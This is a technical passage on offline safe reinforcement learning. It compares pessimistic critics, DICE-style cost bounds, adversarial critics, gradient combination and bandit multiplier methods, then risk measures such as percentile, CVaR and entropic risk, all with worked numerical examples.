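In 2023, Guan, Chen and colleagues, in *VOCE*, criticised conservative actor-critic methods for cutting off trajectories that exceed the constraint, which makes high-reward policies hard to find. VOCE keeps these trajectories and makes both critics pessimistic, by adapting the penalty from conservative Q-learning. Its cost critic $Q_c$ minimises

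$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_c(s,a) - \text{Bellman target})^2\big] \;-\; \chi\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_R}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The last term raises the critic's cost estimates for actions from $\pi_R$, a distribution that represents unfamiliar actions. If there are few enough states to keep the estimates in a table, each update raises the estimate by $\chi\,\pi_R(a\mid s)/\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, where $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is action $a$'s share of the records for state $s$. If an action makes up 1% of the records and 20% of $\pi_R$, a weight of $\chi = 0.1$ adds 2 to its cost estimate at every update. The estimate is an upper bound on the true cost if $\chi$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A similar penalty lowers the reward critic's estimates.

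VOCE then improves the policy in two stages. It first calculates the ideal action probabilities in each state,

$$q(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ controls how far they can move from the current policy $\pi$. It then trains a neural network to imitate them. Suppose the current policy overtakes and brakes equally often, with the values above. For $\eta = 2$, the new probability of overtaking is 88% with $\lambda = 0$ but only 5% with $\lambda = 1$. If the critic underestimates the cost of overtaking as 5 instead of 12, the probability with $\lambda = 1$ is 62%.

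The proof that $Q_c$ is an upper bound applies only if $\pi_R$ is limited to actions that occur in the data. For other actions, the penalty may still raise the estimate, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the result is an upper bound. POCE uses a simpler rule for these actions, giving them the highest cost estimate among the recorded actions in the same state. But if every recorded driver braked safely at a bend, this rule would give an unrecorded swerve a low cost estimate too.

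### An upper bound from reweighted data

COptiDICE avoids learning a separate value for each action of a changing policy. It looks for the policy's visitation frequencies $d(s,a)$, which are the discounted shares of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The problem becomes

$$\max_d\ \mathbb E_d[r] - \alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_d[c] \le \kappa,$$

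where $d^D$ is the distribution of the data, $D_f$ measures how far $d$ departs from it, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for departing. Further constraints ensure that the policy enters each state as often as $d$ claims. Reward and cost are averages per step here, so $\kappa$ is as well. The problem is convex and, as *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in its derivation of the version without a cost limit, strong duality follows from Slater's condition. An algorithm can therefore solve for the multipliers instead of for $d$ directly.

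The solution is a weight $w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ for each record. It depends on the record's advantage,

$$e = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s),$$

where $\nu$ is a learned function that acts as a state value. If $D_f$ uses $f(x) = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, the weight is $\max(0,\ 1 + e/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 1$, a record with an advantage of 0.5 counts one and a half times, and a record with an advantage of $-2$ drops out. The final policy imitates the weighted records.

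The weighted average of the recorded costs is a point estimate of the policy's cost, and Lee and colleagues found that using it directly often led to violations. They replaced it with the highest cost that any plausible reweighting of the data would give:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde p}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D) \le \epsilon .$$

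The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new distribution $\tilde p$ differs from the data, and $\tilde p$ must also keep the state frequencies consistent. The distributions that satisfy these conditions form the uncertainty region. Suppose 10% of the records have a cost of 1 and the rest have none, with all weights $w$ set to 1 and the consistency condition ignored. The point estimate is 0.10, and the upper bound is about 0.145 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.19 for $\epsilon = 0.04$. The algorithm uses this bound to adjust $\lambda$.

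The region can only give more weight to costs that are in the data, so if no record contains a collision, the bound on collisions is zero for every $\epsilon$. By contrast, the Hoeffding interval for 50 records without a collision extends to 0.19. The bound also assumes that the weights $w$ are correct. A related method, CoinDICE, includes their uncertainty in a further optimisation, and its interval provably has the stated coverage as the dataset grows. COptiDICE omits this step to save computation and treats $\epsilon$ as a setting to tune.

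Even so, the upper bound made a large difference in 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, methods that stayed close to the data improved the reward and did better on cost than a method that did not. When it had a cost of 0.11, all the comparison methods severely broke the limit, because staying close to the data now meant imitating unsafe behaviour. Only COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met the limit, though its reward was lower with very small datasets. These results are averages over the 10,000 runs, so they do not show how often the learned policy broke the limit.

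### Two adversarial critics and a reference policy

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a policy that is better than a given reference policy and at least as safe. If the reference is the behaviour policy, their algorithm, WSAC, compares the two through

$$\mathcal L(\pi,f) = \text{average over the data of } \big(f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big),$$

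where $f(s,\pi)$ is the value that critic $f$ gives to the new policy's action and $f(s,a)$ is its value for the recorded action. If $f$ is the true value function of $\pi$, this average equals the improvement over the behaviour policy. Errors that raise all the values in a state equally cancel out.

Each round, the reward critic looks for the function that makes the improvement in reward as small as possible, and the cost critic looks for the one that makes the increase in cost as large as possible. (The paper calls this choice of cost "optimistic", but it is the unfavourable one.) Both critics pay a price, with weight $\beta$, for violating the Bellman equation on the data. The policy then maximises

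$$\mathcal L(\pi,f_r) - \lambda\,\max\{\mathcal L(\pi,f_c),\,0\}.$$

WSAC uses separate worst cases because each critic finds its own unfavourable function. The maximum with zero prevents the policy from raising its score by being safer than the reference, which it can do in the Lagrangian. WSAC also keeps $\lambda$ fixed at a large value instead of adjusting it.

With unlimited data and critic families that contain the true value functions, the safety guarantee has a short proof. Imitating the data gives a score of zero for every critic, so the best policy scores at least zero. Its true improvement in reward is at least as large as the pessimistic critic's estimate, and its true increase in cost is at most the cost critic's. Therefore

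$$\text{true gain in reward} \;\ge\; \lambda \times \text{true increase in cost}.$$

The reward cannot fall, and since WSAC measures rewards as averages per step between 0 and 1, the cost can rise by at most $1/\lambda$. This holds for any $\beta \ge 0$. With finite data, the bounds also include a statistical error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ records and an error from imperfect optimisation. The $1/\lambda$ term in the cost bound becomes $V_{\max}/\lambda$, where $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing this term to 0.1 per step requires $\lambda = 1{,}000$. A large $\lambda$ has a drawback here too, because the optimisation error is measured on a score whose range grows with $\lambda$. With standard optimisers, the number of rounds needed probably grows with $\lambda^2$.

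The critics measure violations of the Bellman equation with a weighted average of the unsquared errors. Random noise in individual records then cancels out, and the method does not need Bellman completeness. To keep real errors from cancelling too, the method requires each critic's average error to be small under every weighting in a chosen family. For example, if a function is 1 too high in half the states and 1 too low in the others, the plain average is zero, but a weighting that counts only the first half gives an error of 1.

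The data need to cover only the reference policy, and this requirement is weaker than a limit on the largest ratio $C_\pi$ used earlier. WSAC's bound depends on the root mean square of the ratio between how often the policy visits each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the records, the largest ratio is 100 but the root mean square is only about 3.3.

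Wei and colleagues conjecture that methods which adjust $\lambda$ during training need data that covers more than a single policy. Such methods have to estimate the cost of every policy they produce along the way to update $\lambda$, and earlier work showed that single-policy coverage is not enough for offline two-player games in general. That result does not settle the question, because the game between a policy and a multiplier is a special case in which the multiplier does not act in the environment.

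WSAC's guarantee is relative to a reference policy, so if the reference has a cost of 0.11 and the limit is 0.1, a learned policy with a cost of 0.11 satisfies the guarantee but exceeds the limit. If the reference is safe, the learned policy is nearly safe. It is also nearly optimal if the reference is the best safe policy and the data cover that policy. Nobody knows the best safe policy in advance, so the reference is usually an existing controller or a policy trained to imitate the data.

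### Combining conflicting gradients

DRCORL, which Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, introduced, can work without a multiplier. It begins by training a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data, to imitate the recorded actions. The learned policy is a simpler network that pays a penalty for departing from this model. At each step of training, the algorithm does the following:

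1. It estimates the policy's cost as the mean of several cost critics plus $k$ times their standard deviation.
2. If this estimate is below $\kappa - h^-$, it updates the policy to increase reward only.
3. If the estimate is above $\kappa + h^+$, it updates the policy to reduce cost only.
4. In the band between them, it combines the two updates.

With a limit of 10, $k = 1$ and $h^- = h^+ = 1$, policy A is in the reward-only zone, B is in the band and C is in the cost-only zone, based on their highest costs in the earlier table (7, 9.5 and 14).

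Within the band, let $g_r$ be the direction that increases reward fastest and $g_c$ the one that reduces cost fastest. If the angle between them is less than 90°, DRCORL takes their average. Otherwise, it first removes from each direction the part that works against the other. Suppose $g_r = (3, 0)$ and $g_c = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their plain average, $(1.2, 0.4)$, would increase the cost, because the reward direction is much longer. The corrected directions are $(1.92, 1.44)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, and their average, $(0.96, 1.12)$, slightly increases reward and slightly reduces cost. If the directions are exactly opposite, the correction reduces both to zero and the policy doesn't change.

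The correction removes conflicts between the estimated directions, but it can't fix a direction that is wrong because the critic is wrong. The convergence theorem shows this limitation. It applies to a simplified version with finitely many states and actions and no penalty for departing from the data, and it bounds both the lost reward and the violation after $T$ steps by

$$O(\epsilon_{\text{offline}}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,T}}\right).$$

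Training for a hundred times as many steps reduces the second term to a tenth of its size. The first term, the error from evaluating policies with a fixed dataset, stays the same however long the algorithm trains.

Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how much more a policy close to the behaviour policy can cost, but it is too loose to be useful. The bound includes the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is the divergence between the policies. For $\gamma = 0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step and a divergence of only 0.01, this allows an increase of about 1,400, while the highest possible total cost is 100. In practice, any protection therefore has to come from the ensemble of cost critics, and the spread of their estimates has no guaranteed relation to their error.

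### A bandit that chooses the multiplier

Chemingui and colleagues return to the game of Le and colleagues but remove the separate estimate of each policy's cost. Their algorithm, O3SRL, allows only a few values of $\lambda$, and treats the choice among them as a bandit problem. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a value of $\lambda$ according to the current probabilities, which start out equal.
2. Replace each recorded reward with $r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa)$. The discounted sum of $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ over all steps is $\kappa$, so the new rewards add up to the Lagrangian.
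3. Train the policy on these rewards for a few steps with an ordinary offline algorithm.
4. Make the chosen $\lambda$ less likely if the policy's estimated value is high, and relatively more likely if it is low.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost limit of 5 and $\lambda = 5$, a step with a cost of 1 loses 4.75 in reward and a step without cost gains 0.25. Step 4 raises the probability of the $\lambda$ that gives the policy the lowest score. This is the largest $\lambda$ if the policy's cost is over the limit, and $\lambda = 0$ if it is under.

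For $K$ values of $\lambda$ and $T$ rounds, the distance from the solution of the game is on the order of

$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}}(n) + \sqrt{K/T} + 1/K .$$

These terms are the error of the offline algorithm with $n$ records, the loss from learning which $\lambda$ to use, and the coarseness of the grid. The best balance is $K \approx T^{1/3}$ values, or about 46 for 100,000 rounds. Chemingui and colleagues used five values between 0 and 5 in their main tests and found that ten helped little more.

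Capping $\lambda$ at 5 is a more serious restriction than the coarse grid. Chemingui and colleagues argue that limiting $\lambda$ to a bounded range leaves the solution unchanged, but this is true only if the range is large enough. Suppose a risky policy costs 1 and earns 10 more than a safe policy that costs nothing, and the cost limit is 0.5. The correct solution uses each policy half the time, which requires $\lambda = 10$. With a maximum of 5, the penalty for always choosing the risky policy is less than the extra reward, so the game's solution has a cost of 1. Le and colleagues correctly state that solving the problem exactly requires $\lambda$ to have no maximum.

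Step 4 of O3SRL still requires an estimate of the policy's value from the fixed data, so the claim that the method avoids off-policy evaluation also needs qualifying. The theorem assumes that this estimate is right on average. A critic that consistently underestimates costs breaks that assumption and makes an unsafe policy look good, and nothing then pushes the bandit towards a large $\lambda$. The method adds no upper bound on cost. Any pessimism comes from the offline algorithm, which receives only the combined reward and so applies one worst case to reward and cost together instead of a separate one to each.

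Finally, the theorem applies to the average of all the policies from training, but the practical version returns only the last one to save memory. In a game of this kind, training can alternate between a cautious policy with a cost of 2 and a risky one with a cost of 18. Their average meets a limit of 10, but the last policy may be the risky one, which exceeds it. O3SRL still met a strict limit on all eight tasks in the authors' own tests, though the theorem does not explain this result.

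## How cautious should the objective be within the region?

The max-min rule scores a policy by its value under the worst model in an uncertainty region, however improbable that model is. A Bayesian posterior also gives each model a probability, so an objective can fall between the average over all models and the worst case. In this section, "region" means an uncertainty region, not a set of states.

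### From the average to the worst case

Let $X$ be a policy's true expected reward, which has a distribution under the posterior. A risk measure summarizes this distribution as one number, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest number.

The mean, $\mathbb E[X]$, makes no allowance for uncertainty. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied for Markov decision processes in 2010, uses the largest value that $X$ reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

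$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \max\{t : \Pr(X \ge t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

VaR stands for value at risk, a term from finance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of $X$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution. The soft-robust objective is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, so its weight sets the degree of caution. Entropic risk is

$$-\frac1\beta \log \mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big],$$

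where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. If $X$ is normally distributed, this equals the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a family that includes the mean, CVaR and entropic risk. An optimised certainty equivalent has the form

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(X) = \max_b\ \big\{\, b + \mathbb E[u(X-b)] \,\big\}.$$

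$X$ can be thought of as an uncertain future income, of which someone can spend an amount $b$ now. The utility function $u$ gives the value of what is left, $X-b$, and weights a shortfall at least as heavily as an equal surplus. Choosing $u(t)=t$ gives the mean. For CVaR, a surplus adds no utility, each unit of shortfall lowers utility by $1/\alpha$, and the best $b$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of $X$.

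For costs, high values are unfavourable, so each measure is mirrored. The table applies the mirrored measures to the estimated costs of policies A, B and C (6 ± 1, 8 ± 1.5 and 8 ± 6), again assuming normal distributions.

| Measure of cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 1$ | 6.50 | 9.13 | 26.00 |
| Soft-robust, half mean and half CVaR | 6.88 | 9.32 | 13.26 |
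| Percentile at 10% | 7.28 | 9.92 | 15.69 |
| CVaR at 10% | 7.75 | 10.63 | 18.53 |
| Worst case within two standard errors | 8 | 11 | 20 |

Entropic risk penalizes A and B mildly, but it penalizes C more than the worst case in the last row does. Its penalty grows with the variance, and C's variance is 16 times B's.

### Policy B passes one test and fails another

With a cost limit of 10, B passes the percentile test and fails the CVaR test, although both use the same beliefs and the same 10%. The two calculations are

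$$8 + 1.28 \times 1.5 = 9.92, \qquad 8 + 1.755 \times 1.5 = 10.63 .$$

The percentile means that B's cost is at most 9.92 with 90% probability. CVaR is the average cost in the remaining 10% of cases. We can also calculate it from the certainty equivalent. B's excess cost above 9.92, counted as zero when the cost is lower, averages 0.071 over all cases. Weighting this excess by ten gives $9.92 + 10 \times 0.071 = 10.63$.

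For normal distributions, choosing between the two measures amounts to choosing a level. A CVaR test at 10% is the same as a percentile test at about 4%, and B would pass a CVaR test at 23%. With other distributions, the measures can disagree more. Suppose two policies each have a cost of 8 with probability 92%, and in the remaining 8% of cases the first has a cost of 12 and the second a cost of 60. At the 10% level, the percentile is 8 for both, but CVaR is 11.2 for the first and 49.6 for the second. The second policy's mean cost is 12.2, so a percentile test can accept a policy that a test on the mean would reject.

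If every violation is equally bad, for example because any violation would end a trial, the percentile matches the requirement exactly. CVaR is the better choice if the harm grows with the size of the violation.

### CVaR as a worst case over beliefs

CVaR also has a second form, as a worst case over a region. For CVaR, the utility function can be written as

$$u(t) = \min_{0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha} \xi\, t ,$$

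because the smallest product comes from $\xi = 0$ for a surplus and $\xi = 1/\alpha$ for a shortfall. Substituting this into the certainty equivalent gives

$$\max_b\ \min_{0\le\xi\le 1/\alpha}\ \big\{\, b\,(1-\mathbb E[\xi]) + \mathbb E[\xi X] \,\big\}.$$

The order of the minimum and maximum doesn't matter here. If $\mathbb E[\xi]$ differed from 1, some choice of $b$ would make the expression as large as we like, so the minimum must use weights that average 1. Therefore

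$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min\big\{\, \mathbb E[\xi X] : 0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb E[\xi] = 1 \,\big\}.$$

The weights $\xi$ change the probability of each model, and no probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Suppose a policy's cost is 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 under five equally likely models. For $\alpha = 0.4$, each probability can rise from 20% to at most 50%. The least favourable belief puts 50% on each of the two models with the highest costs, which gives an expected cost of 11. For $\alpha = 1$, no reweighting is possible and the expected cost is the mean, 8. For $\alpha = 0.2$, all the probability can go to the worst model, which gives 12.

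Maximising CVaR therefore applies the max-min rule to a region of beliefs about models, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that region. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) builds its method on the general theorem that every coherent risk measure is a worst case over some set of reweightings. (Coherent measures satisfy a short list of consistency requirements, and CVaR is one of them.) Entropic risk penalises reweighting instead of capping it, and the penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original belief. COptiDICE puts a hard limit on the same divergence when it computes its upper bound on cost.

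The max-min guarantee required the region to contain the truth. The CVaR region usually excludes certainty about the true model because that belief is too extreme, so CVaR can be higher than the true reward. But CVaR never exceeds the percentile, so the true reward is at least as high as CVaR with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The percentile cannot be written as a worst case over beliefs. Suppose two policies each lose 60 with probability 8% and nothing otherwise, and their losses occur under different models. The 10% percentile loss is 0 for both. A policy that uses each of them half the time loses 30 with probability 16%, so its percentile loss is 30. With a worst case over beliefs, the mixture's loss could never be higher than that of both policies. CVaR falls from 48 to 30 when we mix them. According to *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*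 (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024), the percentile criterion is also NP-hard to optimise, so researchers usually optimise a lower bound instead.

### Why a confidence region can be too large

The usual way to get such a bound is to construct a region that contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$ and apply the max-min rule to it. The bound is valid, but it can be much lower than the percentile. Lobo and colleagues give an example with one action that leads to one of three final states. The rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and $-1$, and the posterior puts the average probabilities at 48%, 48% and 4%. For $\delta = 0.2$, their region contains a model that gives the bad state a probability of 18%, and the worst-case reward is 0.025. They report a percentile of 0.17. (An exact calculation gives 0.15.)

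Most of the uncertainty in this example is about how the probability divides between the two good states. That division doesn't affect the reward, but it widens the region, and the worst case over the wider region gives the bad state a higher probability. The posterior probability that the bad state has at least an 18% chance of occurring is only about 2%, so someone who accepted a 20% risk gets protection suited to a 2% risk.

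Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, explain the excess by comparing two requirements. Let $p^*$ be the true next-state probabilities and $\mathcal P$ the region. A confidence region ensures that

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{p\in\mathcal P} p^\top v \le p^{*\top} v \ \text{ for every } v\Big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

so it protects every possible value function $v$ at once, including one chosen with knowledge of the true model. It also gives a lower bound for every policy. But the user needs a bound only for the policy that the algorithm returns, and for that the inequality has to hold only for this policy's own value function $\hat v$.

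This argument depends on the Bayesian setting. Given the data, $\hat v$ is fixed, so the posterior probability of the inequality is valid even though the algorithm chose $\hat v$ by optimising. For a frequentist, $\hat v$ changes with each dataset, and the optimisation tends to favour lucky errors, which is the optimizer's curse again. However, the Bayesian argument relies on the prior.

Petrik and Russell can't simply build a region for $\hat v$, because $\hat v$ itself depends on the region. Their algorithm, RSVF, breaks the circle by repetition:

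1. Start with one guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest region that gives a valid bound for every value function on the list.
3. Solve the max-min problem with these regions.
4. If the bound is also valid for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise, add that function to the list and go back to step 2.

The loop may never end, in which case the algorithm can fall back on ordinary Bayesian regions for the states and actions that still fail the check.

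In a test with a single step to one of five states, Petrik and Russell asked for bounds that would fail 5% of the time. Over 200 simulated datasets, the bounds from confidence regions never failed, while those from RSVF failed at the intended 5% rate. In problems with many steps, RSVF's bounds were tighter than the others but never failed either. They were more cautious than requested partly because RSVF divides the permitted failure probability among all the states and actions.

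### Percentiles at every step

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit region. Their algorithm draws many models from the posterior and updates the value of each state by

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde P$ is a random model from the posterior. For each action, it calculates the one-step value under every sampled model, sorts the results and takes the percentile. It then repeats the updates until the values settle.

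Each update is equivalent to taking the worst case over a region that depends on the current value function. With plenty of data, this region is much smaller than any Bayesian confidence region at the same level. In at least one direction, the confidence region is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}\,/\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, where $\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}$ and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ are percentiles of the chi-squared and normal distributions. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 2.2 with 5 states and 8.5 with 100.

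The number of states still matters because the bound needs $\alpha = \delta/S$ to be valid in all $S$ states with probability $1-\delta$. With 50 states and $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm must use the 0.1th percentile at every step, which is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean instead of 1.6. Estimating such an extreme percentile also takes well over a thousand sampled models.

Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on four small problems. Each score below is the expected return that a method's policies reached in 95% of the test models, so higher is better.

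| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control, small | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile updates | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Best Bayesian region | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |

The advantage over Bayesian regions is clear only for pest control, since the confidence intervals overlap in the other two problems. When returns had to hold under only 70% of the models, the soft-robust method did better than percentile updates on RiverSwim and pest control. A user who needs little protection may therefore do better with an objective close to the mean. The percentile updates also treat uncertainty about different states as unrelated, so they can combine bad cases that don't occur together in any single model.

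### One risk measure for two kinds of uncertainty

The risk measures so far have covered only epistemic uncertainty. They can also apply to the return of a single episode, which adds aleatoric uncertainty (randomness). Lobo and colleagues regard this as a completely different objective and leave such methods out of their comparison.

ORAAC and CODAC are two early offline methods of this kind. According to Rigter and colleagues, both learn the whole distribution of returns and use it to choose a risk-averse policy. Each uses a separate mechanism to deal with missing data. ORAAC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, while CODAC lowers the values of actions outside the data.

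Rigter and colleagues replace these two mechanisms with a single risk measure. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models and then generates artificial experience:

1. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw several possible next states from the ensemble.
3. Reweight them as CVaR prescribes, so that only the ones with the lowest estimated values remain. With ten candidates and $\alpha = 0.2$, the algorithm picks one of the two worst at random.
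4. Store the step and continue from the new state for a few more steps.
5. Train the policy and critic on a mixture of recorded and artificial steps.

The candidates differ widely if the models disagree, but also if the models agree that the outcome is random. In both cases the worst candidates are much worse than the average, so the policy learns to avoid the action. If the next state's value is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma_E$ from disagreement and $\sigma_A$ from randomness, CVaR at 10% lowers the average by

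$$1.755\,\sqrt{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_A^2} .$$

Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on a simulated currency exchange, where it averaged 64.0 in the worst 10% of episodes and 78.8 overall. Without the reweighting, these figures were 31.4 and 99.7, so the reweighting raised the average in bad episodes by 33 points but lowered the overall average by 21. A version with a single model, which cannot represent disagreement between models, scored 61.3 and 80.1. Nearly all the benefit in this problem therefore came from caution about randomness. In deterministic robot tasks, the reweighting instead mattered because training often became unstable without it.

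1R2R did less well on data that mixed medium and expert behaviour. On a walking task with strong random forces, it scored 10.8 in the worst 10% of episodes, while TD3+BC, a simple method that stays close to the data and makes no allowance for risk, scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues also tuned 1R2R and most of the methods they compared it with by running the policies in the environment, which someone with only offline data couldn't do.

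### The case for separate treatment

Suppose we know that one policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 100 in the other 10%. A second policy has the same cost in every run, but we don't know what it is; we assign a 90% probability to 0 and 10% to 100. A single run has the same distribution of costs under both policies, so a risk measure that combines randomness between runs with uncertainty about the policy can't distinguish them. For someone who will run the policy only once, there is no difference. But if expected cost must not exceed 10, the first policy certainly meets the limit, while the second has a 10% chance of having an expected cost ten times the limit. More data would show which cost the second policy has, but we already know the first policy's cost distribution.

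Combining the two also means that missing data add less to the penalty when the environment is noisy. Under the 1R2R formula, disagreement of $\sigma_E = 3$ lowers the value by 5.3 in a deterministic environment. With environmental noise of $\sigma_A = 4$, the same disagreement raises the penalty by only 1.8, from 7.0 to 8.8.

*Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, ICLR 2025) treats aleatoric risk separately from errors in the predicted return distribution. Its method, MR-IQN, trains several critics that each predict the whole distribution of returns. It measures aleatoric risk with CVaR or a similar measure, and handles prediction errors by taking the worst value of that measure over a region of return distributions. Every distribution in the region has a given mean and standard deviation and lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a critic's prediction. The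 mean is a pessimistic value based on the lowest mean among the critics, the standard deviation is the largest among them, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between any critic's distribution and a pooled distribution made from all of them. The region grows when the critics disagree more.

The worst case has a formula, so the method doesn't have to search the region. When $\varepsilon$ is large enough to have no effect, the worst CVaR lies below the mean by

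$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} ,$$

which is 3 standard deviations for $\alpha = 0.1$. A normal distribution would give 1.755. The extra caution protects against return distributions with a longer bad tail than the critics predict. As with any ensemble, it can't help if all the critics make the same mistake.

In a currency-trading simulation with high leverage, MR-IQN averaged 557 in the worst half of episodes, and the same approach without the region averaged 454. Yoo and Woo describe this as an 18.5% difference, but the standard deviation over the five training runs was 173 for MR-IQN, so the evidence is weak. In a stock-trading simulation, the two were almost equal in the worst half (31.2 and 30.9), and MR-IQN had a lower overall average (74.8 and 80.5). In a drone task, MR-IQN reached the goal in 88% of flights, and in 82% without the region. ORAAC reached it in only 23%, which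 Yoo and Woo attribute to its strict constraint on actions. ORAAC also did badly in tests by Rigter and colleagues, but both groups were comparing it with their own methods.

### Risk at each step or over the whole episode

1R2R uses dynamic risk, which applies the risk measure again at every step, whereas static risk applies it once, to the total return. The difference can be large. Suppose each of 20 steps has an independent 10% chance of losing 1. The average loss is 2, and static CVaR at 10%, the average over the worst 10% of episodes, is 4.6. Dynamic CVaR at 10% counts a loss at every step, for a total of 20, an outcome with a probability of $10^{-20}$.

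Dynamic risk is easier to compute than static risk because each value depends only on the next step. With static risk, the best action can depend on how much reward the policy has already collected. Rigter and colleagues train with dynamic risk but report static CVaR because they found it unclear how to evaluate dynamic risk.

Wang and colleagues provide algorithms and error bounds for both. Their dynamic algorithm is pessimistic value iteration with a certainty equivalent in place of the average over next states:

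$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \mathrm{OCE}_u\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a) .$$

The certainty equivalent accounts for randomness, and the penalty $\Gamma_h$ separately accounts for limited data. The static algorithm adds a budget to the state. It sets the budget to a chosen amount $b$, subtracts each reward received, and applies $u$ to the surplus or shortfall at the end. The policy can then act differently when it is behind its target, and the algorithm only needs to compute ordinary averages.

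For $K$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the static algorithm's loss relative to the best policy is at most on the order of

$$H^2 L_u \sqrt{\frac{C^* S}{K}} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a small error from rounding the budget. $C^*$ measures coverage of the best policy, and $L_u$ is the steepest slope of the utility function. The dynamic algorithm has a similar bound. The slope is 1 for the mean, $1/\alpha$ for CVaR and $e^{\beta H}$ for entropic risk. CVaR at 10% therefore makes the bound ten times larger, and restoring it would take a hundred times as much data. Entropic risk with $\beta = 0.5$ and 20 steps makes it about 22,000 times larger.

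These factors may exaggerate the difficulty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential factor is generally not sharp. They also prove a lower bound on the loss of any algorithm, but for CVaR at 10% the bound is zero, because in the problems used to prove it the worst 10% of outcomes earn nothing whatever the learner does. Their exponential lower bound for entropic risk uses a utility function that favours risk. The results establish how much data is enough, but they don't show that a cautious objective needs so much more data than the mean does.

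### Lower risk in reward does not enforce a cost limit

The methods of Lobo, Rigter, Yoo, Wang and their colleagues apply risk measures to reward, and none of their objectives includes a cost limit. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast through a crowd, for a reliable reward of 90 and a cost of 14, or take a detour, for a reward between 50 and 80 and a cost of 4. Driving through the crowd scores higher under every risk measure in this section. In the drone task, the reward depended on flying towards the goal, and MR-IQN still collided in about 12% of flights.

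Subtracting the cost from the reward doesn't solve this, and it can hide the danger. The fast warehouse robot from the earlier example had the same combined score whether its motors were strong or weak, so a risk measure applied to that score would show no uncertainty, even though the robot breaks its limit if the motors are strong.

The measure must apply to the cost itself to enforce a limit on it, as in the tests of policy B. The user must also decide which uncertainty about cost to limit. A limit on the expected cost under each plausible model addresses epistemic uncertainty, while a limit on the CVaR of cost across episodes also restricts a policy's bad runs even when we know its cost distribution exactly. Reward can then have a separate measure. Using the mean for reward and the 10% percentile for expected cost selects B from the three policies. Replacing the percentile with CVaR changes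 the choice to A, whose estimated reward is 15 lower.

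## Can reward and safety be assigned to different regions of states?

A cost limit sets one trade-off between reward and safety for the whole policy. Another approach divides states by whether the policy can still avoid every future violation. The states where it can are called the feasible region. The policy pursues reward inside this region and only tries to limit the harm elsewhere. The safety of this approach depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates the region's boundary.

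### The worst future violation

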